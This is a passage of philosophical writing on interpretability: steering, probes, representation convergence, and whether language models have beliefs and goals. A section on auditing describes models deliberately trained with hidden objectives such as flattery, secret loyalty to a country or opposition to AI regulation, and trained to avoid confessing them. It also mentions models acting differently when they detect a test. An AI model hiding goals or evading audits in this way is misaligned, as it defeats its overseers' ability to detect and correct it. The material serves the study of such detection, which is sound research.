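Van Fraassen also objects that comparing the available explanations doesn't show that the true one is among them, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. This objection applies wherever we draw the line between observable and unobservable, and it resembles Kyle Stanford's worry about theories nobody has thought of. The problem has already arisen in interpretability, where the first two explanations of networks trained on group operations both proved incomplete.

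Peter Lipton replied that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless the background theories they used to do so were already roughly true. His reply is less convincing for neural networks, because there is still little established theory about what training produces. Interpretability researchers can, however, compare an explanation with the network itself as well as with rival explanations. If every candidate predicts the activations badly, they know that the lot is bad. The comparison doesn't help when many incompatible candidates fit perfectly, as in the small XOR networks.

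### Are there explanations inside networks?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises to new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that interpretability researchers can extract it. They call this the network's ur-explanation, an idealised account of how the structures the network has learned produce its outputs. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. For example, a network might compute the larger of two numbers by averaging them and adding half the gap between them. An explanation in which the network takes the first number and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it would predict the outputs correctly, but it would not be faithful, because its intermediate values differ from the network's.

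They apply the no-miracles argument twice. Networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to anything in the world, so there is an ur-explanation to find. If a researcher's explanation then accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are genuine representations, it would be another miracle if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation. They take their test for representations from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model mistake one input for another. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to meet all three conditions.

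Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be realists about features, by which they mean the variables in a network's computation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

The argument that networks must contain such representations is open to challenge. Success on new data shows that the network as a whole has captured some regularity, but the clock and pizza networks captured the same regularity in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty rules. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that probes and interventions can show that a network uses information about some property, but that this explains the network and doesn't necessarily give scientists a representation of the world that they can use. Scientists using a conventional model agree on which part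 stands for what and reason about the world through those parts, whereas with a standard network they usually just read off its prediction. Kieval thinks that designing the network around existing knowledge of the subject can provide some of what is missing.

The claim that a well-fitting explanation must be close to the truth is even weaker. A perfect fit is not surprising if many explanations fit perfectly, as they did for the XOR networks, and somebody has searched for one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is stricter because it requires an explanation to predict the activations themselves. Some of the explanations that fit the XOR networks would fail this test, but there is no guarantee that exactly one would pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful.

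Even a unique ur-explanation might be impossible to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that a model might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that most or all of what matters in a model's behaviour is understandable, and suggest that the explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights. They call this explanatory optimism and say that they do not argue for it. The no-miracles argument therefore establishes a compact ground only if this conjecture, or something like it, is also true.

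### Explanatory virtues

If several explanations fit the data, one may still be better in other ways. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is accuracy, the probability of the data given the explanation. Another is fruitfulness, the same probability for data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.

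Co-explanation measures how well an explanation E ties separate observations together:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> | E) / (P(x<sub>1</sub> | E) × … × P(x<sub>n</sub> | E))]

Suppose that under explanation E, one circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects in both English and Spanish, and that circuit has a 50% chance of working. The model then gets both languages right with probability 0.5, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.25. The ratio is 2, which is 1 bit of co-explanation. An explanation with two unrelated circuits would score 0 bits.

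A good explanation should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of a score, log accuracy minus complexity, so that no small edit improves it. Suppose the character-count explanation assigns a probability of only 1/8 to one line break that the model made. Adding an exception for that line would gain 3 bits of accuracy. If the exception took 40 bits to state, the score would fall by 37, so the explanation is better without it. But there can be many local maxima, so two quite different explanations may both be hard to vary.

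Which explanation is simplest depends on what one counts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) favour explanations with few active entries, so one can learn nine combinations of colour and shape instead of the six separate directions. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed measuring the total length of the description instead. Ignoring how strongly each entry is active, it takes about 3.2 bits to pick one of nine combinations, and the same to pick one of three colours and one of three shapes. The six-entry dictionary then gives the shorter total description because the dictionary itself is shorter. They report that this measure also gives a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

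By these standards, current methods have clear weaknesses. Some SAE entries barely affect the model's output, so researchers could change them without making the explanation less accurate. Circuit studies usually treat each task separately and rarely appeal to general laws about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. For modular addition, the obvious proof runs the network on all 12,769 input pairs. An explanation that captures how the network works can shorten the proof, while a poor one leaves the proof long or the bound weak. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models.

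Van Fraassen would say that simplicity and unity are reasons to use a theory, not to believe it. For neural networks, whether they are also reasons for belief depends partly on the empirical question of whether training tends to produce simple mechanisms. The drop in complexity during grokking suggests that it sometimes does, but the tangled mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it often doesn't. Which explanation is best also depends on its purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust its tone.

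### Hacking's argument from manipulation

Ian Hacking thought experiments provide better support for realism than explanations do. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists looking for fractional electric charges on a small ball of niobium. They sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that anything people can spray must be real.

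Hacking argues that experimenters regularly use electrons to affect other things, and that they could not do this if there were no electrons. Philosophers call this position entity realism, because it supports belief in electrons without requiring belief in any particular theory about them. Hacking requires that experimenters use a supposed entity as a tool for investigating something else, and does not think experimenting on it is enough.

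A critic can reply that people may manipulate something successfully while being wrong about what it is. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red mercury calx and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He thought he had made air without phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist. Priestley was handling something real, as he believed, but he misunderstood what he had done to produce it.

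In interpretability, the closest thing to spraying electrons is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. The usual recipe, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) sets it out, starts with a set of positive prompts P and a set of negative prompts N, and compares their average activations:

δ = average of h over P − average of h over N

h′ = h + αδ

Here h is the activation at one layer and α is the steering strength. Suppose cheerful prompts give an average activation of (2, 1) and gloomy ones (0, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the cheerful prompts are also longer, and length adds 3 to the second number, the vector becomes (2, 3) and may affect more than cheerfulness. *AutoLexSteer* warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, wording or format as well as in the intended concept.

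Nobody doubts that a steering vector exists, since researchers calculate it themselves. They need evidence for their description of it as the direction the model uses to represent cheerfulness. Steering is therefore more like Priestley's case than Hacking's.

### What steering experiments have found

Steering often works. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues computed 171 vectors for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that steering with them changed the model's behaviour in tests where it had to choose between fixed options.

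In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), researchers used 200 questions to find a direction associated with correct answers, then steered the open model Qwen2-7B along it on 617 other questions. At full strength, the added vector was about a quarter as long as a typical activation. Results under the strongest positive and strongest negative steering differed by 9.1 percentage points. The controls, which were random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one, had no statistically significant effect. The researchers repeated the experiment on five more models, and in all six the effect specific to the learned direction was at least 4 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it did not come merely from disturbing the activations.

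Other concepts are harder to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found steering had small average effects and low reliability on several datasets. It treats these failures as signs that the model doesn't represent the concept as a single fixed direction. For example, the direction might rotate with the context, or the concept might be entangled with others.

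It may be possible to predict when steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that steering tends to work better when the activations for the two sets of prompts are well separated. In an artificial experiment with known features, the angle between the calculated direction and the true one also tended to be smaller when separation was better. This is some evidence that steering succeeds because the vector is close to a direction the model uses, but the true direction in a real model is not known, so the vector cannot be compared with it.

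### Effects through an unused pathway

An intervention can also succeed by making a model do something it never normally does. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network of three inner units. In a version of their example, units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no connection to the output. The table shows what happens when someone copies activations from a run on 7 into a run on 3.

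| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, with only the sum of units 1 and 2 copied from input 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Input 3, with units 1 and 2 both copied from input 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In normal use, only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Copying only the sum means changing the activations along a direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The output becomes 7, just as it would if unit 3 were copied, so this direction also seems to carry the input to the output. But the intervention produced that result by using a difference in unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally dormant.

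Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model that had to choose between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that changing one direction in one of the model's components reduced its preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing that component's entire activation, which includes the direction, increased the preference by 8%. Such a mismatch is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof, since a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Checking that the intervention is of normal size doesn't help detect an illusion either, because the change along a learned direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

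A better check is to repeat the intervention without the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Another is to measure how much each part of the direction varies over ordinary inputs, and in the example unit 2 never varies.

Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and someone who only wants to control a model may agree. But a driver with a flat battery can start a car by pushing it, which does not show that the car normally starts that way. Similarly, meeting Hacking's criterion shows what people can do with a direction, but not whether the model uses it. The evidence that it does is better when the model's activations along that direction also track the behaviour without any steering. In Llama 2, for example, the similarity between a behaviour's steering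 vector and the model's ordinary activations predicted where in a text that behaviour appeared.

Rebuilding a mechanism is a more demanding test. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. They traced how earlier neurons detect lines and combine them into curves, then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. If the rebuilt version works, the description includes everything essential to the task, but showing that the original network works the same way requires examining its weights and activations.

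### Agreement between models

In 1913 Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods used evidence as different as the jittering of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity, and gave similar estimates. This helped convince many remaining sceptics that atoms exist, because it was hard to see why such different methods would agree otherwise.

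In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes pictures, text and brain activity as different projections of one underlying reality, and infers that more capable models should match brain activity better.

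The argument for realism from agreement between models has three premises: separately trained models come to represent things in similar ways, they would be unlikely to do so without a common cause, and the best candidate for that cause is the structure of the world. Critics have challenged both the claim that models agree and the claim about what causes the agreement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the apparent agreement was real, using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items in one model with those in the other. With too few items, CKA scores are high even for unrelated models. With only two pictures, any two models that tell them apart get a perfect score on the standard linear version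 of CKA. Larger models have more dimensions, which also raises their scores by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. This gives deeper models more chances of a high score, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

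Another measure held up much better. It compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts how many match. About 1% would match by chance. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. However, the distances to those neighbours did not agree between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

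Later papers dispute how much this result rules out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so it leaves wider convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or everything.

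Agreement about neighbours may also reflect only coarse structure. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 20 topics of about 51 items each, and both models separate the topics but capture no finer distinctions. If each model's ten neighbours for an item were drawn at random from the 50 others on the same topic, the two lists would share 20% of their entries on average, about twenty times the chance level.

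### Shared data and design

The models that researchers compare have a lot in common, unlike Perrin's methods, which shared little apart from the atoms. All the models in Gröger and colleagues' main test use the transformer, the standard design for language models. Human language had also shaped two of the families of vision models, since one, CLIP, learned from pictures with captions and another learned to predict labels that people had chosen. Two other families learned from unlabelled pictures, so their agreement with language models is harder to explain by the influence of language, although people still decided what to photograph and what to write about.

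Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to shared data, scale and training objectives. *From Plato to Aristotle* supports part of this explanation by proving that, in two simplified kinds of model, the training procedure or the objective determines which forms of agreement reliably recur between runs. Comparisons with untrained networks of the same design could show how much agreement comes from the design alone.

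Shared data is a serious alternative to convergence on reality as an explanation of why models agree. If a popular myth appears in most of the texts that models learn from, they may all represent it in the same way even though it is false. This explanation is less damaging to belief in structure inside models, because real agreement would mean that the structure is not an accident of one training run, whether it comes from the world or the data. Agreement would still not reveal the mechanism, since two networks can represent the same items as neighbours but compute their answers differently. In the final layer of language models, some agreement can even follow from identical predictions alone.

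### Between realism and instrumentalism

Realists and instrumentalists can accept the same experimental results. A realist thinks that a successful account of a model describes something that is there, while an instrumentalist asks only that it help people predict and control the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features. Rabiza takes a similar view of mechanisms, following philosophers who treat parts as genuine components even when scientists have only inferred them. He thinks, though, that practical interests decide how far down to take the analysis. Paulo and Belrose are closer to instrumentalism, since they recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations.

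Williams and colleagues are pluralists, in that they doubt a network has one true division into parts. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several, a pluralist can accept both versions, though researchers often see the split as a failure to find the real units.

In 1989, John Worrall defended a compromise called structural realism. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel had derived equations for the reflection of light from the theory that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. Worrall concluded that we should believe a successful theory's claims about structure, and be more cautious about its claims about what has that structure. Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis fits this view because it concerns relations between items and leaves open which features, if any, produce them.

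The mathematician Max Newman identified a problem for structural realism in 1928. Claiming only that some relations among a set of things have a certain structure conveys almost no information, because one can define relations with any structure on any large enough set. The proof that flexible maps can align any algorithm with a network relies on a similar freedom. A structural realist therefore has to specify which relations count, such as nearness in the model's activations or the effects of interventions.

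Daniel Dennett proposed another middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). For him, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots might show vertical bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, the bars can be described in a few words and the errors identified with about 70 bits. If a quarter are wrong, the errors take about 725 bits, so the pattern is still real but shortens the description much less. If half are wrong, the pattern doesn't shorten it at all. Two people can also describe the same picture with different patterns, one simpler and the other more exact, and both patterns can be real.

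Dennett's standard is close to that of a compact ground, which also requires a description far shorter than the full list. It explains how the character count can be real even though it is nothing beyond the activations, and how a small dictionary and a large one can both describe something real. But the model may not use a pattern found in its activations. In a network with random weights, the SAE direction for "lion" may shorten the description of the activations and so be real by Dennett's standard, although the network has learned nothing about lions. A compact ground must also produce the behaviour, so researchers need evidence that changing the pattern changes what the model does through the pathways it normally uses.

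## Attributing beliefs and goals without seeing their basis

People who use language models say that a model knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or that it wants to please them, and seldom talk about directions or circuits. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. For example, one person can believe that it will rain while another only hopes so. Attributing such attitudes to a model often helps people predict what it will do, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so also implies anything about the model's internals.

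### Three views of belief

Gilbert Ryle held that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. A skater who believes the ice is thin, for example, skates warily and warns others. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of this view, called dispositionalism, also includes dispositions to have feelings, such as surprise if the ice turns out to be thick. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this broader kind of view wide dispositionalism and distinguishes it from a narrow kind.

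A narrow dispositionalist can judge whether a language model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without finding anything in particular inside it. They would check whether it answers "Paris" under many wordings of the question, corrects people who say Rome, and plans trips accordingly. If it does these things only some of the time, Schwitzgebel would allow that it is in between believing and not believing. A wide dispositionalist also has to know whether the model is disposed to have experiences, which neither its replies nor its weights show directly.

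Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Dennett described a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although the code contained no explicit rule to that effect.

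Behaviour alone fits too many interpretations. A chess program that gives away its queen may want to win but have miscalculated, or it may want to lose and have calculated perfectly. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can make sense of any behaviour, so interpreters have to assume some standard of how a rational agent would think. Even with such a standard, pure interpretationism may imply that thermometers have beliefs. A supplemented version also requires a system to meet background conditions, one of which could exclude machines that only look up stored replies.

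Jerry Fodor's representationalism requires more. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe it as the view that a belief is an inner state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, and plays the right causal role. A representationalist would therefore look inside the model for a state that represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris and helps produce all the relevant answers. They would say that Dennett's chess program has no belief about its queen, only a tendency to move it early. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Schwitzgebel as saying that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief.

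### Logging a model's thoughts

David Lewis's problem of interpretation is how to work out what an imaginary man, Karl, believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Davidson had allowed the interpreter only a person's behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts Lewis's version to neural networks, where the interpreter can have nearly all the computational facts. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would record a model's attitudes as they change. During a chess game, the log might show a goal of winning, a judgement that a queen move would probably win, and then a goal of making that move.

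A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a model's beliefs and goals. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake may be predicting one or trying to cause one. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and neither they nor probes can reliably tell beliefs from goals. Chalmers notes that a "sycophancy" feature, which activates when a model flatters people, may mark a trait of the model's behaviour without the model having any concept of sycophancy, let alone a goal of flattering.

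A complete log might also have to be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. For example, a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would presumably agree, if asked, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements active at a given time, logging only the most significant attitudes, or having the log answer queries.

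These are sensible ways to keep the log short, but they don't settle whether a model believed "p or q" before it was asked, if it had stored p but not yet worked out "p or q". A dispositionalist can say that it did, since it would have agreed whenever asked. A strict representationalist would say that it believed only p. On either account, the belief in "p or q" is grounded in the stored p and whatever the model uses to handle "or". That ground can be compact even though it supports endlessly many beliefs, so a log could be finite if it recorded stored items and rules instead of beliefs.

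The limit of derived beliefs is harder to set. A model that can multiply has to do some work to find that 317 × 489 is 155,013, and few people would say that it believed this all along. A representationalist who counts easily derived beliefs has to decide how easy the derivation must be.

Editing a model can help show what it stores and what it derives. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if it derived the advice from a stored belief. But when other researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Either the model stored the fact separately for each direction, from tower to city and from city to tower, or the edit had changed something narrower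 than a belief.

The content of a model's beliefs may depend partly on things outside the model. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is a different substance from our water. Its inhabitants could be internally just like us, yet their word "water" would refer to the other substance. If the same is true of models, even a perfect record of weights and activations would not determine everything a model's beliefs are about. Chalmers replies that descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" would usually be good enough for a log of a model's beliefs.

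He also suggests avoiding disputes about whether models have minds by speaking of generalised attitudes, which are defined so broadly that even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. This makes the project easier to start, but a log of generalised attitudes would not show that a model has beliefs in Fodor's sense.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. The theorems that recover a world model from an agent's choices avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend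 examining the model's internals, which researchers can access far more easily than a person's. They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation should mostly mark truths as true.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and meaning, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values and two wordings of one claim get the same value.
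- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for confusing the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They think some critics commit it when they argue that a model trained to predict the next token can't have beliefs because prediction is all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point using evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but still produced creatures that often track the truth.

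A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences as true or false from a model's activations, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance.

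Friedman and Duede describe an explanation from later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions related to truth. One tracks truth in general, and the other tracks it with the sign reversed for negated sentences. The table shows an idealised case in which a probe adds the two values.

| Sentence | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
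| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This probe is perfect on the sentences without negations, and nothing in that data would lead the training procedure to prefer the general direction. But it can't tell truth from falsehood on the negated sentences. The model could therefore have a general representation of truth that the early probes failed to isolate.

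A dataset can also fail to separate truth from other properties. Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A direction that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could therefore pass a test for truth. Requiring coherence doesn't exclude it, because people's common opinions are fairly consistent too.

More recent results are encouraging but mixed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence, using simple true and false statements, that large models represent truth linearly, as a direction in their activations. Altering activations along this direction changed whether models treated a statement as true, but the direction seemed to differ between some closely related kinds of statement. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria.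 They report strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and uniformity when they trained the probes on diverse data.

A model could fail the uniformity test and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it would let people read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answer. A dispositionalist would say that a model has beliefs even if it tracks truth by a different method for each subject, but such a model would be of little use for building a lie detector.

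Goals have received less attention than beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) conclude that language models have robust inner representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Because a desire has to move whoever has it to act, finding that a model represents an outcome does not show that the model desires it.

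### Why inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. To be safe, a builder may accept that a job will cost the maximum estimate without believing it. Similarly, a model prompted to assume that a patient is allergic to penicillin may reason consistently from that assumption. The state behind its answers could guide its output, cohere with its other states and arise for any subject, much as a belief would.

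Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptances can shift with the stakes. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the situation and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede compare studying a model's internals without its behaviour to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, an example they take from neuroscientists criticising their own field. Nobody would discover flight that way, and someone who had never seen a bird fly would not know what to look for in the feather.

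This is a good objection to probes trained and tested only on lists of isolated sentences. It is less damaging to inspection in general, because researchers can vary the context while running a probe. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) did something like this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* and found that the directions described as beliefs are sensitive to preceding sentences. Some sensitivity is desirable, since a belief should change when the context supplies new evidence.

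Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence also has a weakness, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. The two kinds of evidence fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to collect both.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour or goal into a model and investigators try to find it, so their findings can be checked against a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied such a case in 2025, using a model trained to have a hidden objective. Their techniques included asking the model to write the user's next message and having it continue plain text with no chat format. Both make the model write outside its role as an assistant, where it may reveal what it has learned to withhold. Investigators can use these techniques without reading the weights, but they need more control over the input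 than an ordinary chat window allows.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess made 56 models. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

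| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain-text continuations of many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model for many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. Five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. These tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

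These results are not enough to conclude that behaviour is better evidence than inspection. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, which may elicit little trace of a behaviour that only appears in special contexts, while the best behavioural tools had a helper to vary their prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The scores measure what one investigator did with each tool, so they may understate what the tool revealed.

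The results of behavioural audits depend just as much on where the investigator looks. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17. When it could also read conversations from an automated auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The program's scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so they elicited some behaviours and distracted the investigator from others.

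Even a successful audit usually finds a disposition without finding its basis, but the basis affects how hard the disposition is to find. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but much less often on models trained on example conversations, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

### From planted goals to ordinary ones

Audits of models with planted goals give an estimate of how often a search detects such goals, but planting a goal can change a model in ways that ordinary training would not. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other groups had released for such audits. Some had been trained to decide whether to buy a car by a hidden rule and to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain its decision, one of these models gave no reasons. An auditor who questioned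 it would fail because the training had damaged the model, not because the model was hiding anything.

Damage to a model can also make it harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were about to produce a token, on 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Success rates on damaged models may therefore understate how well inspection works on undamaged ones.

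Other side effects make them too high. Training on a narrow set of documents can leave traces of the subject in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Researchers can find these traces by subtracting the original model's activations from the retrained model's. This method would not cleanly isolate a goal that emerged during ordinary training, because any earlier version of the model would also lack many other things it has since learned.

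Wang and colleagues suggest training methods that do less damage, including averaging the altered weights with the original ones. This should make planted models more realistic, but a planted goal would still be certain to have a short description, because someone wrote it down in a sentence. The changes that produce it are limited too. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour by adding the product of two much thinner matrices to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, about 1 million numbers specify such an addition, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. A goal from ordinary training need not have a short description or a basis of limited size, so an auditor who found no goal they could put in a sentence might be examining a model with a real tendency that no sentence captures.

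### Two robots that stop at 7

Suppose two robots move along a track with positions numbered 0 to 10, and both always go to 7 and stop. One stores the number 7 and moves towards whatever number it has stored. The other has a separate instruction for each position: go right at positions 0 to 6, stay at 7, and go left at 8 to 10. They make the same move from every position, so no test of their behaviour on the track could tell them apart. Does each of them have the goal of reaching 7?

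A narrow dispositionalist and a pure interpretationist would both say that either both robots have the goal or neither does, because they behave alike, as do two networks that return the larger number by different mechanisms. Dennett would call "it is heading for 7" a real pattern in both robots, because it replaces eleven separate facts about where each one moves. A supplemented interpretationist could distinguish the robots by requiring a goal to have a certain kind of cause. A wide dispositionalist would need to know whether having a target rather than rules made any difference to what, if anything, the robots feel.

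A representationalist would say that only the robot has a target, because only the robot has a state that represents 7 and directs its movements. This judgment is harder to make about language models, because a goal spread over many units could still be a single state with the right content and effects. As with algorithms, the representationalist also has to restrict which mappings from activations to contents are allowed. Otherwise, the claim that one of two models lacks a goal representation means little.

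The robots do differ in how they respond to changes. To redirect them to position 3, an engineer would change one number in the robot with a target, but five instructions, for positions 3 to 7, in the robot with rules. Now suppose a developer retrains both robots to go left from 5, and each changes as little as possible. The robot with a target has to store a number below 5. If it stores 4, it will go to 4 from everywhere. The robot with rules changes only its instruction for position 5. If it starts at 0, it will reach 5 and then move back and forth between 4 and 5 forever, but if it starts at 10, it will still stop at 7.

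If someone says that a robot wants to reach 7 and means only that it will go there, they are right about both robots and are making no claim about what is inside them. But if they expect one correction to change the robot's destination everywhere, they are assuming it has a stored target, and they would be wrong about the robot with rules. The developer could test this expectation by inspecting the robots, or by retraining a copy of each and watching where it goes.
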